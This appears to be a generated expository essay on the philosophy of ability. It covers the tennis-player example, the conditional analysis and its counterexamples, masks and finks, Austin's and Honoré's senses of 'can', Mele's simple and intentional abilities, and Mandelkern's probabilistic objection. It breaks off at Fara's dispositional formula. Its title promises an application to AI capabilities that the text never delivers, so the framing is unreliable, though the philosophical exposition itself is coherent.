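# General and specific ability: five philosophical analyses and how they classify AI capabilities

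## Ability and opportunity: the background

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "ability," and a standard illustration uses two equally skilled tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball. The other has neither and is miles from a court. In one sense both can serve, since they have learned how and have done it many times. In another sense only the player at the line can, because only she is in a position to serve now.

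The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), which uses this example, calls the two senses general ability and specific ability. A general ability is a standing competence, which a person can have without any present opportunity to use it. A specific ability is an ability to do the thing here and now, which requires the opportunity as well. Opportunity means the circumstances outside the agent that must hold before she can use an ability, in this case a racquet, a ball and a court. Both players have the general ability to serve, but only one also has the specific ability. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré drew a distinction of this kind in 1964. Others have since redrawn it under various names, and it is an open question whether they all drew the same one.

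A specific ability requires more than opportunity. Jaster (2020) points out in *Agents' Abilities* that philosophers also deny the specific ability to someone with a temporary physical impairment. A trained cyclist with a broken leg cannot ride today, even though nothing is wrong with the bicycle or the road. Much of the literature does not distinguish the broken leg from the missing racquet. A person keeps the general ability in both cases, but having it requires being able to do the thing across a range of situations, so a beginner does not acquire it by hitting one lucky serve.

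### What counts as an ability

People and objects have many kinds of powers. A glass can break, and a person can understand French. In the encyclopedia's taxonomy, an ability is a power that relates an agent to an action. The fragility of a glass is not an ability because a glass is not an agent. The power to understand French belongs to an agent, but it is not an ability either, because understanding a sentence is not typically an action. Someone who knows French and overhears a conversation in it will understand it whether she wants to or not. Speaking French is an action, so the power to speak it is an ability.

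Jaster thinks this is too narrow. People naturally say that a patient has lost the ability to digest food, and most adults have the ability to read street signs without meaning to, which a first grader may not have yet. She counts these as non-agentive abilities. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "ability", and the boundary is vague because philosophers do not agree on what an action is. But Jaster, too, treats abilities to act as the paradigm, and nearly all the examples in the literature on general and specific ability involve people doing something on purpose, or failing to.

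Abilities do resemble fragility in one way, since a person can have an ability without using it, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Aristotle dismissed as absurd the view that a builder can build only while he is building. If he was right, no record of what people do will settle what they are able to do, so a theory of ability also has to consider what they would or could do in situations that may never arise.

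### The conditional analysis

The best-known attempt to do so is the conditional analysis:

*S is able to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.*

Some versions of the analysis use "chose", "intended" or "wanted" instead of "tried". David Hume suggested something close to it in 1748, and G. E. Moore gave it its modern form in 1912. It is a good first guess, since a person who can whistle would generally whistle if she tried, and a person who can't would try and fail. Anyone who rejects the analysis needs to explain why it is right so often.

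The standard way of evaluating these conditionals helps to show where the analysis goes wrong. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and worlds are closer to the actual one the more they resemble it. "If p were the case, q would be the case" is true, roughly, when q holds in the closest worlds in which p holds.

To test whether someone can do A, we find the closest world in which she tries to do A and check whether she succeeds there. The phrase "if and only if" means that passing this test is both sufficient and necessary for having the ability, and there are counterexamples to both claims.

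Keith Lehrer gave a counterexample to the conditional analysis of ability in 1968. A man is offered a bowl of candy containing small round red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and is unable to touch one. Yet it may be true that if he had chosen to take one, he would have taken it. While the aversion lasts, he never chooses to take one, so the closest world in which he does is one where the aversion is gone, and in that world he takes the candy.

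Replacing "try" with "want", "choose" or "intend" does not help. Peter van Inwagen describes a patient who cannot raise her arm because she is in a coma, which rules out wanting, choosing and intending as thoroughly as it rules out trying. Donald Davidson proposed in 1973 that the analysis should start from beliefs and desires that would make the action reasonable, but Lehrer's man cannot have a desire for red candy. A more recent repair, by Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues in 2017, requires that there be some "practically available" action such that, if the agent tried to do that action, she would do A. Taking the candy is presumably not practically available to this man. But an action that is available in this sense looks very much like one the agent is able to do, and Mandelkern and colleagues do not explain availability any further.

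According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ordinary notion of ability has psychological requirements as well as physical ones, so a person can be right that he cannot touch a spider even if his fingers work. This is a fair answer to the objection that the man does have the ability, in a non-psychological sense, because nothing is wrong with his arm. Restricting the analysis to one of the two kinds of ability doesn't help either. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that someone with a phobia of spiders lacks both the general and the specific ability to touch one.

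The counterexample to the other claim goes back to J. L. Austin. A good golfer tries to hole an easy putt and misses. It is false that she would have holed it if she had tried, because the closest world in which she tries is the actual world, where she missed. But good golfers do not lose the ability to hole short putts each time they miss one, so she has the ability even though the conditional is false. Some philosophers would count a few neighbouring worlds as equally close, including some where the putt drops. Jaster shows that the conditional is still false on this view, because the actual world remains among the closest and one failure there is enough to make it false.

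This time the defender can use the distinction between general and specific ability to reply that the conditional analysis may be an account of specific ability only. The golfer keeps her general ability to hole such putts, but she lacked the specific ability on that green at that moment. Vetter and Jaster point out that if you reach for a coin and it slips through your fingers, the defender has to say that you were unable to pick it up just then, and has to say the same whenever anyone tries to do something and fails. That is not absurd, but it means that among people who try, all and only those who succeed have the specific ability. The reply also leaves the candy case unresolved.

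### Dispositions, masks and finks

Philosophers ran into much the same trouble when analyzing dispositions. A disposition is a property that a thing shows under certain conditions and has even when it is not showing it. Fragility is the standard example. The obvious analysis of it is another conditional, on which a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck.

A crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam packing would survive a blow, so the conditional is false, but the glass is still fragile. The packing is a mask, which stops the disposition from showing but doesn't remove it. Now suppose that a different crystal glass would turn into steel just before any blow landed. It would also survive, yet it is fragile while it is still crystal. Whatever would cause the change is a fink, which would remove the disposition just as it was about to show. The conditional can also be true of things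 that are not fragile. A concrete block attached to a bomb that is set to go off at the first knock would break if struck.

Lewis (1997) wrote in *Finkish Dispositions* that C. B. Martin had decisively refuted the simple conditional analysis of dispositions. Martin's argument had circulated as folklore for years before it appeared in print.

Jaster argues that these cases cannot be answered by reading "if something struck it" as "if something struck it and nothing interfered". Michael Fara's example is a kazoo, which is disposed to buzz when someone blows through it. One can prevent the buzz by stuffing the kazoo with paper, waxing the reed, putting a finger over the end or dunking the end in honey. No list of such tricks will ever be complete, and all they have in common is that they prevent the buzz. So the repaired analysis amounts to the claim that a thing is fragile if it would break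 when struck unless something stopped it from breaking, which is true even of an anvil. Likewise, a cramp, a panic, a rope round the legs or an overcrowded pool can each stop a swimmer from swimming, and a definition of the ability to swim cannot list every such obstacle.

If conditionals fail even for glasses and kazoos, the golfer's missed putt may reveal more about conditionals than about ability. Several philosophers have drawn this conclusion and treat abilities as a kind of disposition. The comparison also helps explain the case of the tennis players. Vetter and Jaster note that a glass's fragility depends mostly on its internal structure and persists when its surroundings change. Whether the conditional is true depends on all the circumstances, including any packing around the glass. General abilities, like fragility, persist when the surroundings change. Someone who can do a handstand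 keeps that ability when she steps onto a rocking boat, although she would fall over if she tried one there. Because the conditional's truth depends on the boat, it looks more like an account of specific ability than of general ability.

### Why free will comes into it

Most of these arguments come from the debate about free will, where it matters whether a person who acted in one way could have acted in another. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, and it seems to imply that nobody could have acted differently. Moore and later A. J. Ayer used the conditional analysis to resist that conclusion. They argued that even if the past settled that someone would lie, it can still be true that she would have told the truth if she had chosen to. But an opponent can ask whether this defence secures a specific ability or only a general one.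 Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, observes that those who think determinism rules out free will can accept that people in a deterministic world have many general abilities that they are not using. A man strapped into a chair still has the general ability to walk, because there are plenty of situations in which he does walk. If determinism threatens any ability, it threatens the specific ability to do otherwise there and then. A general ability may well be too little for blame, since nobody would blame the man for staying in the chair just because he has the general ability to walk. Harry Frankfurt's examples, from 1969, raise the same question. An agent does something of her own accord, but if she had been about to choose differently, an onlooker would have altered her brain to make her choose as she did. Most philosophers judge that she is responsible although she could not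 have done otherwise. Someone who thinks that responsibility requires only the general ability to do otherwise can reply that she had that ability all along, but this reply is not available if responsibility requires the specific ability.

### What a formulation has to do

A good formulation of the distinction must allow that the player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific one. The conditional analysis cannot do this, because it offers a single condition and so gives only one verdict for each person and action. The distant player would fail if she tried to serve from where she is standing, so the analysis implies that she cannot serve, even though in one sense she still can.

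An account of ability also has to explain how general and specific ability are related. They look like two modes of a single kind of power, so it is hard to believe that "able" simply has two unrelated meanings, as "bank" does.

Angelika Kratzer's work on the meaning of "can" suggests a possible answer. She holds that "can" expresses possibility relative to some body of facts, and that the context of the conversation determines which facts. If someone has stolen Jane's bicycle, it is still possible for her to ride it relative to the facts about her body, but not once we include the theft. General and specific ability would then be the same notion, with more facts held fixed for specific ability. As an account of ability itself, however, this has the awkward consequence that what Jane is able to do would seem to depend on what other people are interested in when they talk about her.

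Anthony Kenny raised another difficulty, a logical one, in 1975. If it is possible that a card is red or black, then it is possible that it is red or possible that it is black. Ability does not seem to work that way. Someone given a shuffled pack, face down, is able to pick out a card that is either red or black on request, but she is not able to pick out a red one on request, or a black one. Some philosophers have answered Kenny with possible-worlds accounts that require success across a set of worlds instead of in just one. But even a sound logic of "can" would not settle how general and specific abilities are related. Philosophers disagree about which explains the other. Some hold that a specific ability is a general one plus an opportunity, and others that a general ability is a pattern of specific ones.

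## Austin's and Honoré's senses of "can", 1956 to 1964

Philosophers who describe a specific ability as a general ability plus an opportunity are mostly following J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who argued from the details of ordinary English. In *Ifs and Cans*, a lecture to the British Academy, Austin (1956) argued that "he could have done it" does not mean "he would have done it if he had chosen", or anything else of that form. He was arguing against Moore and his colleague Patrick Nowell-Smith. Nowell-Smith had imagined a man reading Jane Austen's *Persuasion* in bed who could have read *Emma* instead, but not *Werther*, because he did not know German.

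### Three uses of "can"

Austin thinks that "could have" can mean different things. Someone who says "He could have read *Emma* but he had no copy" means that the man had the ability to read it but not the opportunity. When a tennis player's opponent sends up a lob, a high, slow ball that a good player would smash, "He could have smashed it, only he is no good at the smash" means that the player had the opportunity but not the ability. Sometimes we mean that a person had both, so that he "really actually fully can here and now". Austin calls this the "all-in" sense. The man in bed could have read *Emma* in this sense if he was able to read a novel like that, had a copy to hand and had nothing to stop him.

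The opportunity-only sense is neither general nor specific ability as usually defined, but it is common enough. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, points out that "able" also has this sense. We might say that a man is able to apply for a British passport because he is a British citizen, whether or not he could fill in the form correctly.

In the ability-only sense, a man can read *Emma* even while he has no copy, because "can" here refers to a skill he already has. Austin first says something like the view that this sense is the all-in sense with an "if" left out, so that "he can read *Emma*" means he could read it, all-in, if he had a copy. He then has second thoughts. "He could have read *Emma*, if he had had a copy" contains an "if", but a speaker who says it is still asserting outright that the man had a certain ability. The present tense makes this clearer, since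 nobody would be tempted to call "he can" a conditional when it means only that he has the skill.

In the all-in sense of "can", a person must also actually have the opportunity. Nowell-Smith's final analysis was that the man would have read *Emma* if there had been a copy, if he had not been struck blind and so on, and if he had wanted to read it more than to do anything else. Austin replied that this implies that there was no copy and that the man was blind, in which case he certainly could not have read it. Nowell-Smith had confused saying that certain conditions were met with saying what would have happened if they had been met.

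Neither ability nor opportunity includes wanting to do the thing. Nowell-Smith had argued that it would be odd to say that Smith has the ability to run a mile, the opportunity and an overriding motive, and yet does not run it. Write *p* for the ability, *q* for the opportunity, *r* for the motive and *s* for the action. If Nowell-Smith is right, we can infer:

*If p, then (if q and r, then s).*

He concluded that having the ability simply means that Smith will run if he has the opportunity and the motive. But for that he also needs the converse:

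*If (if q and r, then s), then p.*

Austin points out that this does not follow. Since *p*, *q* and *r* play the same part in the premise, the same reasoning would let us define opportunity as whatever leads to action given ability and motive, and motive as whatever leads to action given ability and opportunity. Austin calls these suggestions fantastic. So the man in bed may have had everything the all-in "can" requires but preferred *Persuasion*.

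Austin does not offer this as a finished theory. He admits that words like "skill", "capacity" and "right" would need sorting out too. He also thinks "know" behaves much like "can". If I say you know what is in my hand, I may mean that you could identify it if you got a look at it, or that you are well placed to identify it if you know about such things, or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin* traces a distinction between abilities, opportunities and particular exercises of abilities through much of his work, including his writing on knowledge. Austin claims to be certain only that each of these verbs has a central all-in use, with the other uses clustered around it. This is a little surprising, because he describes the all-in sense by combining the other two.

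### The missed putt

In the footnote about the missed putt, already familiar as a counterexample to the conditional analysis, Austin also makes a stronger, positive claim. He kicks himself for missing because, he says, he could have holed it in the conditions precisely as they were. He does not mean that he could have holed it if the green had been flatter or the wind had dropped. He adds that further experiments might confirm this. Presumably he would put the ball back on the same spot and hole it nine times out of ten.

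Surely something caused him to miss, one might object, and whatever it was made him unable to succeed. Austin's answer is that this objection comes from a modern belief in science, on which everything has an explanation. The word "can" goes with an older set of beliefs, on which a human ability is liable to fail now and then for no reason. (He does wonder, in passing, whether bad luck and bad form are sometimes reasons.)

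Austin had a better reply available. This one tells us what speakers of English have traditionally believed, and they may have been wrong. If neuroscientists found the cause of every missed putt, Austin would apparently have to give up his claim. But the objection's step from "something caused him to miss" to "something made him unable to hole it" is doubtful. Perhaps the golfer's attention wandered for half a second. That may be why he missed, but it doesn't follow that he was unable to keep his mind on the ball. Austin could have accepted that every miss has a cause and rejected this step. Elsewhere in the lecture, however, he says that to be prevented from doing something is to be rendered unable to do it, so he would need to explain how a lapse of attention can cause a miss without preventing success.

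### Honoré's two tests

Honoré's *Can and Can't* (1964) distinguishes a particular "can" from a general one. Philosophers usually credit him with a test for each. In the particular sense, someone who tried and succeeded could do it, and someone who tried and failed could not. In the general sense, someone can do something if she usually succeeds when she tries, so some failures are allowed. A locksmith who opens nearly every lock she works on, but tried and failed to open your front door this morning, can pick locks in the general sense but could not pick yours in the particular sense.

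Kittle lists Honoré's "particular" and Austin's "all-in" among half a dozen names for the kind of ability that requires an opportunity. He notes that many philosophers who use these names think they are all explaining the same distinction, although they conceive of it differently. Austin's and Honoré's senses give opposite answers about whether Austin could have holed the putt he missed. In Honoré's particular sense he could not have, because he tried and missed. On Honoré's account, Austin's claim that he could have holed it is true only in the general sense, meaning that he is good at short putts.

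This would not satisfy Austin. If a dog had run off with the ball, he would still have been good at short putts, but he would have had no reason to kick himself. He claims that he could have holed that putt on that green, and he thinks that missing it does not refute the claim. Neither of Honoré's senses allows for such a claim, because the particular "can" depends on the outcome and the general "can" isn't about any one occasion.

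Austin's and Honoré's senses of "can" are closer when an attempt succeeds. Austin says that in ordinary English, if a man does something, it follows that he has the ability to do it, although he has reservations about calling this a direct verification. Kenny disagreed. *Agency and Practical Abilities* (2017) quotes his example, in which he is never sure whether "seize" is an exception to the rule about "i" before "e", so he guesses and is right half the time. Each time he is right, he spells "seize" correctly, but he still cannot spell it. Honoré's distinction fits this case well. Kenny could spell the word in the particular sense on each lucky occasion, but he cannot spell it in the general sense, since getting it right half the time is hardly succeeding as a rule.

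### Who is right about the putt

Plenty of ordinary usage supports Honoré. Kittle quotes a novel in which a driver swerves into an empty lane to avoid a collision, is "unable to complete the manoeuvre" and clips the car in front. It would be perverse to tell the driver that he was able to complete it and merely didn't. When we try hard to do something and fail, we normally say that we couldn't do it. Honoré's test also makes particular claims easy to check, which matters if someone's guilt depends on them.

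But usage supports Austin too. Golfers say "I could have holed that" about easy putts but not about forty-foot ones. A defender of Honoré can reply that this is the general "can", and that the golfer kicks himself because he fell below his usual standard. That explains some of the regret, but not why the golfer withdraws the remark when he learns that a spectator had nudged the ball, even though his usual standard hasn't changed. He seems to have meant that nothing stood in his way on that occasion.

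If the particular "can" depends on the outcome, a golfer who says "I can hole this" before she putts is in effect predicting that she will hole it if she tries. Austin denies that she means this, because she may try and miss and still not be convinced that she could not have done it. I think the two cases of failure are easier to understand if we notice how much effort the agent has in reserve.

The driver was at his limit, so his failure is good evidence that he couldn't do the manoeuvre at that moment. The golfer was well within his limits, so one miss is weak evidence of inability. Under Honoré's particular test, both failures are conclusive.

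The disagreement matters in law, where negligence can depend on what a person could have noticed. *Could've known better* (Greenberg, 2024) discusses the English case of Adomako, an anaesthetist whose patient died after an oxygen tube came loose during an operation. An alarm sounded, and Adomako spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened without checking the tube. One expert witness thought a competent anaesthetist should have recognised the problem within fifteen seconds. By Honoré's test for the particular sense of "can", Adomako could not have worked out what was wrong, since he tried and failed.

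Greenberg accepts that it seems unfair to blame someone who had only a general ability to take precautions. But he argues that being unaware of a risk does not by itself remove the specific ability, because unawareness is neither a missing opportunity nor something that interferes with the agent. On these terms, Adomako is blameworthy only if he had a specific ability that he tried and failed to use. Austin's all-in sense of "can" allows this, but Honoré's test for the particular sense rules it out, even though Greenberg cites Honoré for the distinction between general and specific ability.

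### What the tests leave open

No single percentage of successes defines "as a rule". *Agency and Practical Abilities* gives the example of basketball, where making 40% of three-point shots would be outstanding but making 60% of free throws would be abysmal. The standard depends on how hard the task is and on what people who practise it expect of each other. Kenny thought a single success might be enough for some tasks, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. *Agency and Practical Abilities* argues that even this could be a fluke.

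The general test also requires us to specify the circumstances of the attempts. A golfer may hole nearly every short putt in practice and miss half of them in tournaments, so whether she succeeds as a rule depends on which putts we count. Kittle later based a separate distinction on this question. If we count only putts from one spot, on one green, in one afternoon's weather, "she succeeds as a rule" is very close to what Austin says about his own putt, and it fits his remark about further experiments. Perhaps he was making a general claim about an unusually narrow range of circumstances. If so, the general and the particular "can" may differ in degree, at least until we narrow the range to a single attempt.

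More seriously, the particular test cannot be applied when nobody tries. Most claims that someone could have acted differently are about things the person never attempted. The man in bed never tried to read *Emma*. Austin mentions a list of murder suspects, all of whom could have committed the murder and one of whom did. The innocent suspects made no attempt, so there is no success or failure to judge from.

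To decide whether a suspect could have committed a crime, detectives ask whether he had the strength and the skill, whether he had access to the victim and whether anything stopped him. Nowell-Smith proposed much the same procedure for *Emma*. He would show that the man has managed tasks of similar difficulty often enough to rule out a fluke, and that nothing prevented him on this occasion. The conditional analysis would instead say that an innocent suspect could have done it if he would have succeeded had he tried, but the man who cannot touch red candy is a counterexample to that analysis.

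If the detectives' kind of evidence is enough to show what the suspects could have done, it seems to be enough for the putt too. Suppose two equally good golfers have identical short putts. One picks up her ball because her opponent has conceded the hole, and the other putts and misses. By the detectives' standard, the first golfer could have holed her putt. It would be strange if the second could not have, when the only difference we know of is that she tried. A defender of Honoré has to say that we learned something from the attempt that we would otherwise have had to guess, and that we may be wrong about the first golfer.

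Kittle objects that Austin never explains what "really actually fully can here and now" requires. Austin doesn't say whether being "fully able" differs from being "really able", or whether the phrase means being able to do something with everything held fixed. If it does mean that, "here and now" adds nothing, since facts about the here and now are already held fixed.

Holding everything fixed would have the unacceptable result that people are able to do only what they actually do. Gardner (2013), in *Reasons and Abilities*, considers what happens if every impediment counts against an ability, including a person's disinclination, ignorance, bad temper and bad luck. Whatever explains why she didn't do something is then an impediment, so she was unable to do it. The man who preferred *Persuasion* could not have read *Emma*, and Austin could not have holed his putt. So when Austin says that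 he means the conditions precisely as they were, he can't be including the exact movement of his arms, because with that movement the ball was always going to miss. He presumably means the green, the ball, the weather and his general state that day. But he gives no rule for deciding which conditions to include, and a defender of Honoré could ask why a gust of wind should count but a wandering mind should not.

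## Mele's two distinctions among abilities, 2003

Honoré's particular and general "can" differ both in whether they concern a single occasion and in how reliable the success has to be. In *Agents' Abilities* (2003), a paper that shares its title with Jaster's later book, Alfred Mele separates the question of whether an ability belongs to an occasion from the question of how much control it involves.

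### The golfer in his office

Mele had not golfed for years when he wrote the paper, but he says he is able to golf. He also says he is not able to golf just now, because he is in his office and "it is too small to house a golf course". As Kittle points out, the second statement doesn't contradict the first. If it did, we could not distinguish Mele from a colleague who has never learned to golf, since neither can golf in an office.

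Mele claims to have what he calls a general practical ability, but he lacks the specific practical ability, which can be an ability to do something now or on some stated later occasion.

A specific ability requires an opportunity at the time of the action, which may be later than the time at which we say that someone has the ability. One of Kittle's examples is the sentence "Louise is able to pick Roger up from work at 6pm". If it is noon and Louise's car is at a garage across town, the sentence can still be true, provided she will have the car back by five. Similarly, Mele may lack the specific ability to golf now but have the specific ability to golf on Saturday morning, if he has booked a round.

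Suppose a woman cannot swim but has a place on a good swimming course in June. Is she now able to swim across the lake in August? Kittle reports that Mele, like Austin, explains a specific ability as a general ability plus the opportunity to exercise it. She does not yet have the general ability to swim. So either she is not yet able to swim the lake in August and will only become able to, or the explanation should refer to the general ability she will have by then. Ordinary speech seems to allow both answers, depending on how confident we are about the lessons.

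### Simple and intentional ability

Suppose someone throws a fair die and rolls a six. She had what Mele calls a simple ability to roll a six, since doing something is enough to show that one had the simple ability to do it. But she was not able to roll a six intentionally. To be able to do something intentionally, a person needs some control over whether she does it. She threw the die on purpose and may have been hoping for a six, but nothing she did made a six more likely than a two. Anyone who has the intentional ability also has the simple one, but the die example shows that a person can have the simple ability without the intentional one.

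People can lack control even when chance plays no part. Mandelkern's *Chance, Ability, and Control* (2024) describes a lift in which the wires for two buttons are crossed, so that pressing "2" takes a passenger to the third floor and pressing "3" takes her to the second. A passenger who doesn't know this gets in on the ground floor. She can get to the second floor, and will if she tries to go to the third, but she will fail if she tries to go to the second. In Mele's terms, she has the simple ability to reach the second floor but not the intentional ability, which she would gain as soon as someone told her about the wires. The only information that would help the woman with the die is a prediction of how each throw will land.

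Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, gives another case in which someone lacks only information. Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know its ten-digit combination. She can dial those ten digits, and dialling them would open the safe, so in one sense she can open it. Schwarz says that she can open it "effectively" but not "transparently". Roughly, someone can do a thing effectively if some decision open to her would cause her to do it. She can do it transparently if she can do it simply by deciding to, which requires her to know what doing it would involve.

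This pair of terms resembles Mele's but doesn't match it exactly. Maisy could decide to dial the right digits, and the safe would open. The woman with the die can decide how to throw it, but that doesn't settle how it lands. She presumably cannot roll a six even effectively, although she has the simple ability to do so.

Intentional ability also depends on how we describe the action. In a footnote in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, Clarke credits Mele with the observation that doing something intentionally plausibly requires having some thought of doing it. In Schwarz's example, Charley can intentionally play the *Moonlight Sonata* but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. He therefore can't intentionally play Eddie's favourite piece, even though he would move his fingers in the same way.

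### Abilities that support a promise

Mele adds a third level, a more reliable kind of ability that he associates with promising. Suppose a cook's soufflés rise seven times in ten. When one rises, she has made it intentionally, because she knew what she was doing and it worked. But she would be rash to promise a guest a soufflé tonight, because she can't count on succeeding, even though she has a good deal of control over the result.

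Mele presents these distinctions as a partial foundation for work on topics such as free will, moral responsibility and weakness of will. They matter for free will because van Inwagen has required an ability to do otherwise that is strong enough to support a promise. That looks too demanding, since a smoker may be free to refuse the next cigarette without being in a position to promise that she will. Mele has conjectured instead that the ability to do otherwise need not be stronger than the ability the person exercised in doing what she did.

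### How the distinctions cross

Clarke distinguishes general from specific ability and simple from intentional ability, citing Mele for both distinctions. If the two distinctions are independent, every combination should have an example. The lower row of this table is for abilities that are simple but not intentional.

| | General | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Mele in his office, who knows how to golf | A golfer on the first tee with her clubs |
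| Simple only | Someone with no die to hand, who could roll a six if she had one | Someone who throws a fair die and rolls a six |

The upper row is secure, but both cells in the lower row are open to doubt, especially the general one. The only standing competence here is in throwing dice, and it is the same for every number on the die. The definition also causes a problem, because doing something proves that a person has the simple ability to do it, but as Mandelkern says, nobody thinks that doing something once shows that a person can do it in general. So a general simple ability would need some other test.

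Even if the woman with no die can roll a six but not a seven, that is at least as much a fact about dice as a standing fact about her. Charley on a day when he has no piano is a better example. He has a standing, hard-won ability to play the piece that Eddie likes best, but he has no opportunity to play it, and he can't intentionally play it as Eddie's favourite. He fits this cell only because his performance depends on a skill, whereas rolling a six does not.

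The example in the specific cell is open to doubt because rolling a six may not be something the woman does. Throwing the die is an action, but its landing on six might just be something that happens afterward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the boundary of "action" is vague. But we say that people hit bullseyes, and a beginner's hole-in-one goes on his scorecard, so excluding every lucky result would rule out a lot of what people ordinarily count as doing things.

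If the specific cell does contain the woman who rolled a six, the gloss of specific ability as general ability plus opportunity is wrong for simple abilities. She was able to roll a six on that throw, but she had no general competence at rolling sixes. The gloss works only for the upper row, where a person brings a skill to the occasion.

### How much control is enough

Control comes in degrees. Mandelkern's main example is Susie, an ordinary five-year-old who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. She has some control over whether she hits it, because she can choose whether to try, whereas nobody now has any control over whether it rained yesterday. If Susie's degree of control were enough for an intentional ability, almost every simple ability would be intentional, so anyone who wants to distinguish the two has to require more control.

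Someone's chance of success when she tries is a poor measure of her control, though the philosopher Malte Willer has defended a condition of this kind, which requires that she have a good chance. Mandelkern also describes Ginger, who makes 10% of her free throws. Someone who tries to roll a six with a fair die succeeds more often, about 17% of the time. But when Ginger's ball goes in, it is reasonable to say that she put it there intentionally, because she aimed it and would have done worse without aiming. It is better to compare how often someone succeeds when she tries with how often she would succeed if she threw without aiming. Aiming presumably improves Ginger's chance of success, but it makes no difference to the chance of rolling a six.

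This makes control a matter of degree, so there will be borderline cases. Susie may do slightly better when she aims than when she shuts her eyes, but most people would still attribute her rare bullseyes to luck. On this measure, practice could take her gradually from simple to intentional ability, with no particular throw on which she acquired it. The distinction can still be kept, as can the one between being bald and not being bald, but "intentional ability" cannot mark a sharp boundary between what someone is and isn't to blame for not doing.

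Usain Bolt is a harder case. Schwarz notes that people readily agree that Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he can't choose to run at exactly that speed. He controls how hard he runs, and no one would compare his time to a lucky throw, but he was trying to run as fast as he could, not to finish in exactly 9.58 seconds. He has an intentional ability to run the race in that time if this requires only that the time be due to his skill, but not if he must be able to hit it at will. Bolt controls the activity but not the precise result, and a simple contrast between luck and control doesn't settle which kind of control matters.

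### Mandelkern's objection

Mandelkern argues that ability doesn't require control. Suppose Susie will throw a dart at 3 pm, and someone asks how likely it is that she will be able to hit a bullseye then. Mandelkern's answer is 0.1%. If being able to hit it required control, the answer would be zero, because we already know she has none. Yet it seems plainly true that she might be able to hit it.

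Perhaps people who give this answer are thinking about whether she will hit the bullseye, and have lost sight of whether she is able to. Mandelkern has a good test for this. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that Susie will throw at all. The chance that she will hit the bullseye falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she is able to hit it seems to stay at 0.1%. Likewise, if there is a 20% chance that the coach will send Ginger on to take a free throw, the chance that she will make one is 2%, while the chance that she is able to make one is still 10%. In such cases the probability of being able to do A follows a simple rule:

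*Pr(S is able to do A) = Pr(S does A, given that S tries to do A).*

Mandelkern offers this only as a default. It fails in the lift example, where the passenger is able to get to the second floor but won't get there if she tries.

One could avoid the objection by treating control as a presupposition of ability claims, something a speaker takes for granted when she makes one. The question about Susie would then be defective, like asking for the chance that a man will miss "another" rent payment when he has never missed one. But the question doesn't sound defective, and people answer it with a number.

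Much of this supports Mele. If trying to do something and succeeding is enough for being able to do it, then success proves a kind of ability, as Mele says of simple ability. But his test doesn't settle whether, before the throw, the woman with the die is certainly able to roll a six, because nothing rules it out, or whether there is only a one-in-six chance that she is able to. Mandelkern's rule gives the second answer. If she has rolled a three, the conditional analysis he favours implies that she wasn't able to roll a six on that throw, and Honoré would agree.

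Mandelkern's argument is a bigger problem for Mele's intentional ability. A defender might say that "able" has another sense besides the one Mandelkern describes, and that this other sense requires control. Mandelkern replies that if it did, we could sensibly say that there is no chance at all that Susie is able to hit a bullseye at 3 pm, though she might hit one. He finds no reading on which this is coherent. His evidence is his own judgments, informal polling and a few speakers of Hindi and French, so it isn't overwhelming, but the sentence does sound contradictory.

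The best reply is that Mele never needed a second sense of "able", because his second kind of ability is the ability to do A *intentionally*, and that word can mark the distinction. We can say that Susie has no chance of being able to hit a bullseye intentionally, though she might hit one. Mandelkern's own principle can also be applied to hitting the bullseye intentionally. If Susie tries to do that and succeeds, she was able to do it, but her lucky throw doesn't meet that condition.

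Anyone who gives this reply needs to explain why so many philosophers have thought that ability itself requires control. Loets builds on Mele's work to offer an explanation in *Inexact Ability*. When someone says that Ann is reading Shakespeare, we assume that she is doing it intentionally and hasn't just glanced at a line of his on a billboard. Loets argues that we often hear "able to do A" as "able to do A intentionally" in the same way. This would explain why a speaker can say that she is able to raise her voice right now, but not by a precise number of decibels, even though any increase must be by some precise amount. On Loets's account, she means that she can intentionally raise it, but can't intentionally raise it by, say, exactly seven decibels.

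That example doesn't refute Mandelkern, who can say that she is very unlikely to produce exactly seven decibels if she tries, which is good reason to deny that she is able to. But Loets's idea does suggest why Mandelkern's test sentence sounds contradictory. It uses "hit a bullseye" twice, and listeners tend to understand the phrase the same way both times. Whether they take it to cover only intentional hits or lucky ones too, they hear the speaker saying that Susie might do something she has no chance of being able to do, which makes no sense. Schwarz likewise attributes the difference to what counts as doing the thing, rather than to a change in the meaning of "can".

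The distinction still matters on this view. Suppose Maisy could prevent a tragedy by opening the safe. Schwarz points out that we wouldn't blame her for failing to open it, although she could have dialled the digits. She lacked the ability to open it intentionally, and that excuses her whether or not we call it a separate kind of ability.

But the reply does change Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability. They become one kind of ability to do two different things, like being able to walk and being able to walk quietly. Being able to do something reliably enough to promise it doesn't fit this pattern, because reliability isn't a way of making a soufflé. Mandelkern's probabilities suit it better. There is a 70% chance that the cook is able to make one tonight, and she should promise it to her guest only if she can be nearly certain that she is able to.

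## Abilities as dispositions and Whittle's global and local abilities, 2003 to 2010

Austin, Honoré and Mele all allow that a person can keep a competence when she has no chance to use it, but their distinctions leave open what this competence is. Michael Smith in 2003, Kadri Vihvelin in 2004 and Michael Fara in 2008 gave similar answers. They held that an ability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, or something very similar. Randolph Clarke named their view the "new dispositionalism".

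### Back to trying

By then most philosophers had given up on the conditional analysis of ability. But simple conditionals fail for fragility too, and nobody concludes from this that fragility has nothing to do with being struck. Perhaps "she would do it if she tried" is likewise a poor way to state a real connection between ability and trying. Fara's formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, keeps the trying and drops the conditional:

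*S has the ability to do A in circumstances C if and only if S has the disposition to do A when, in circumstances C, she tries to do A.*

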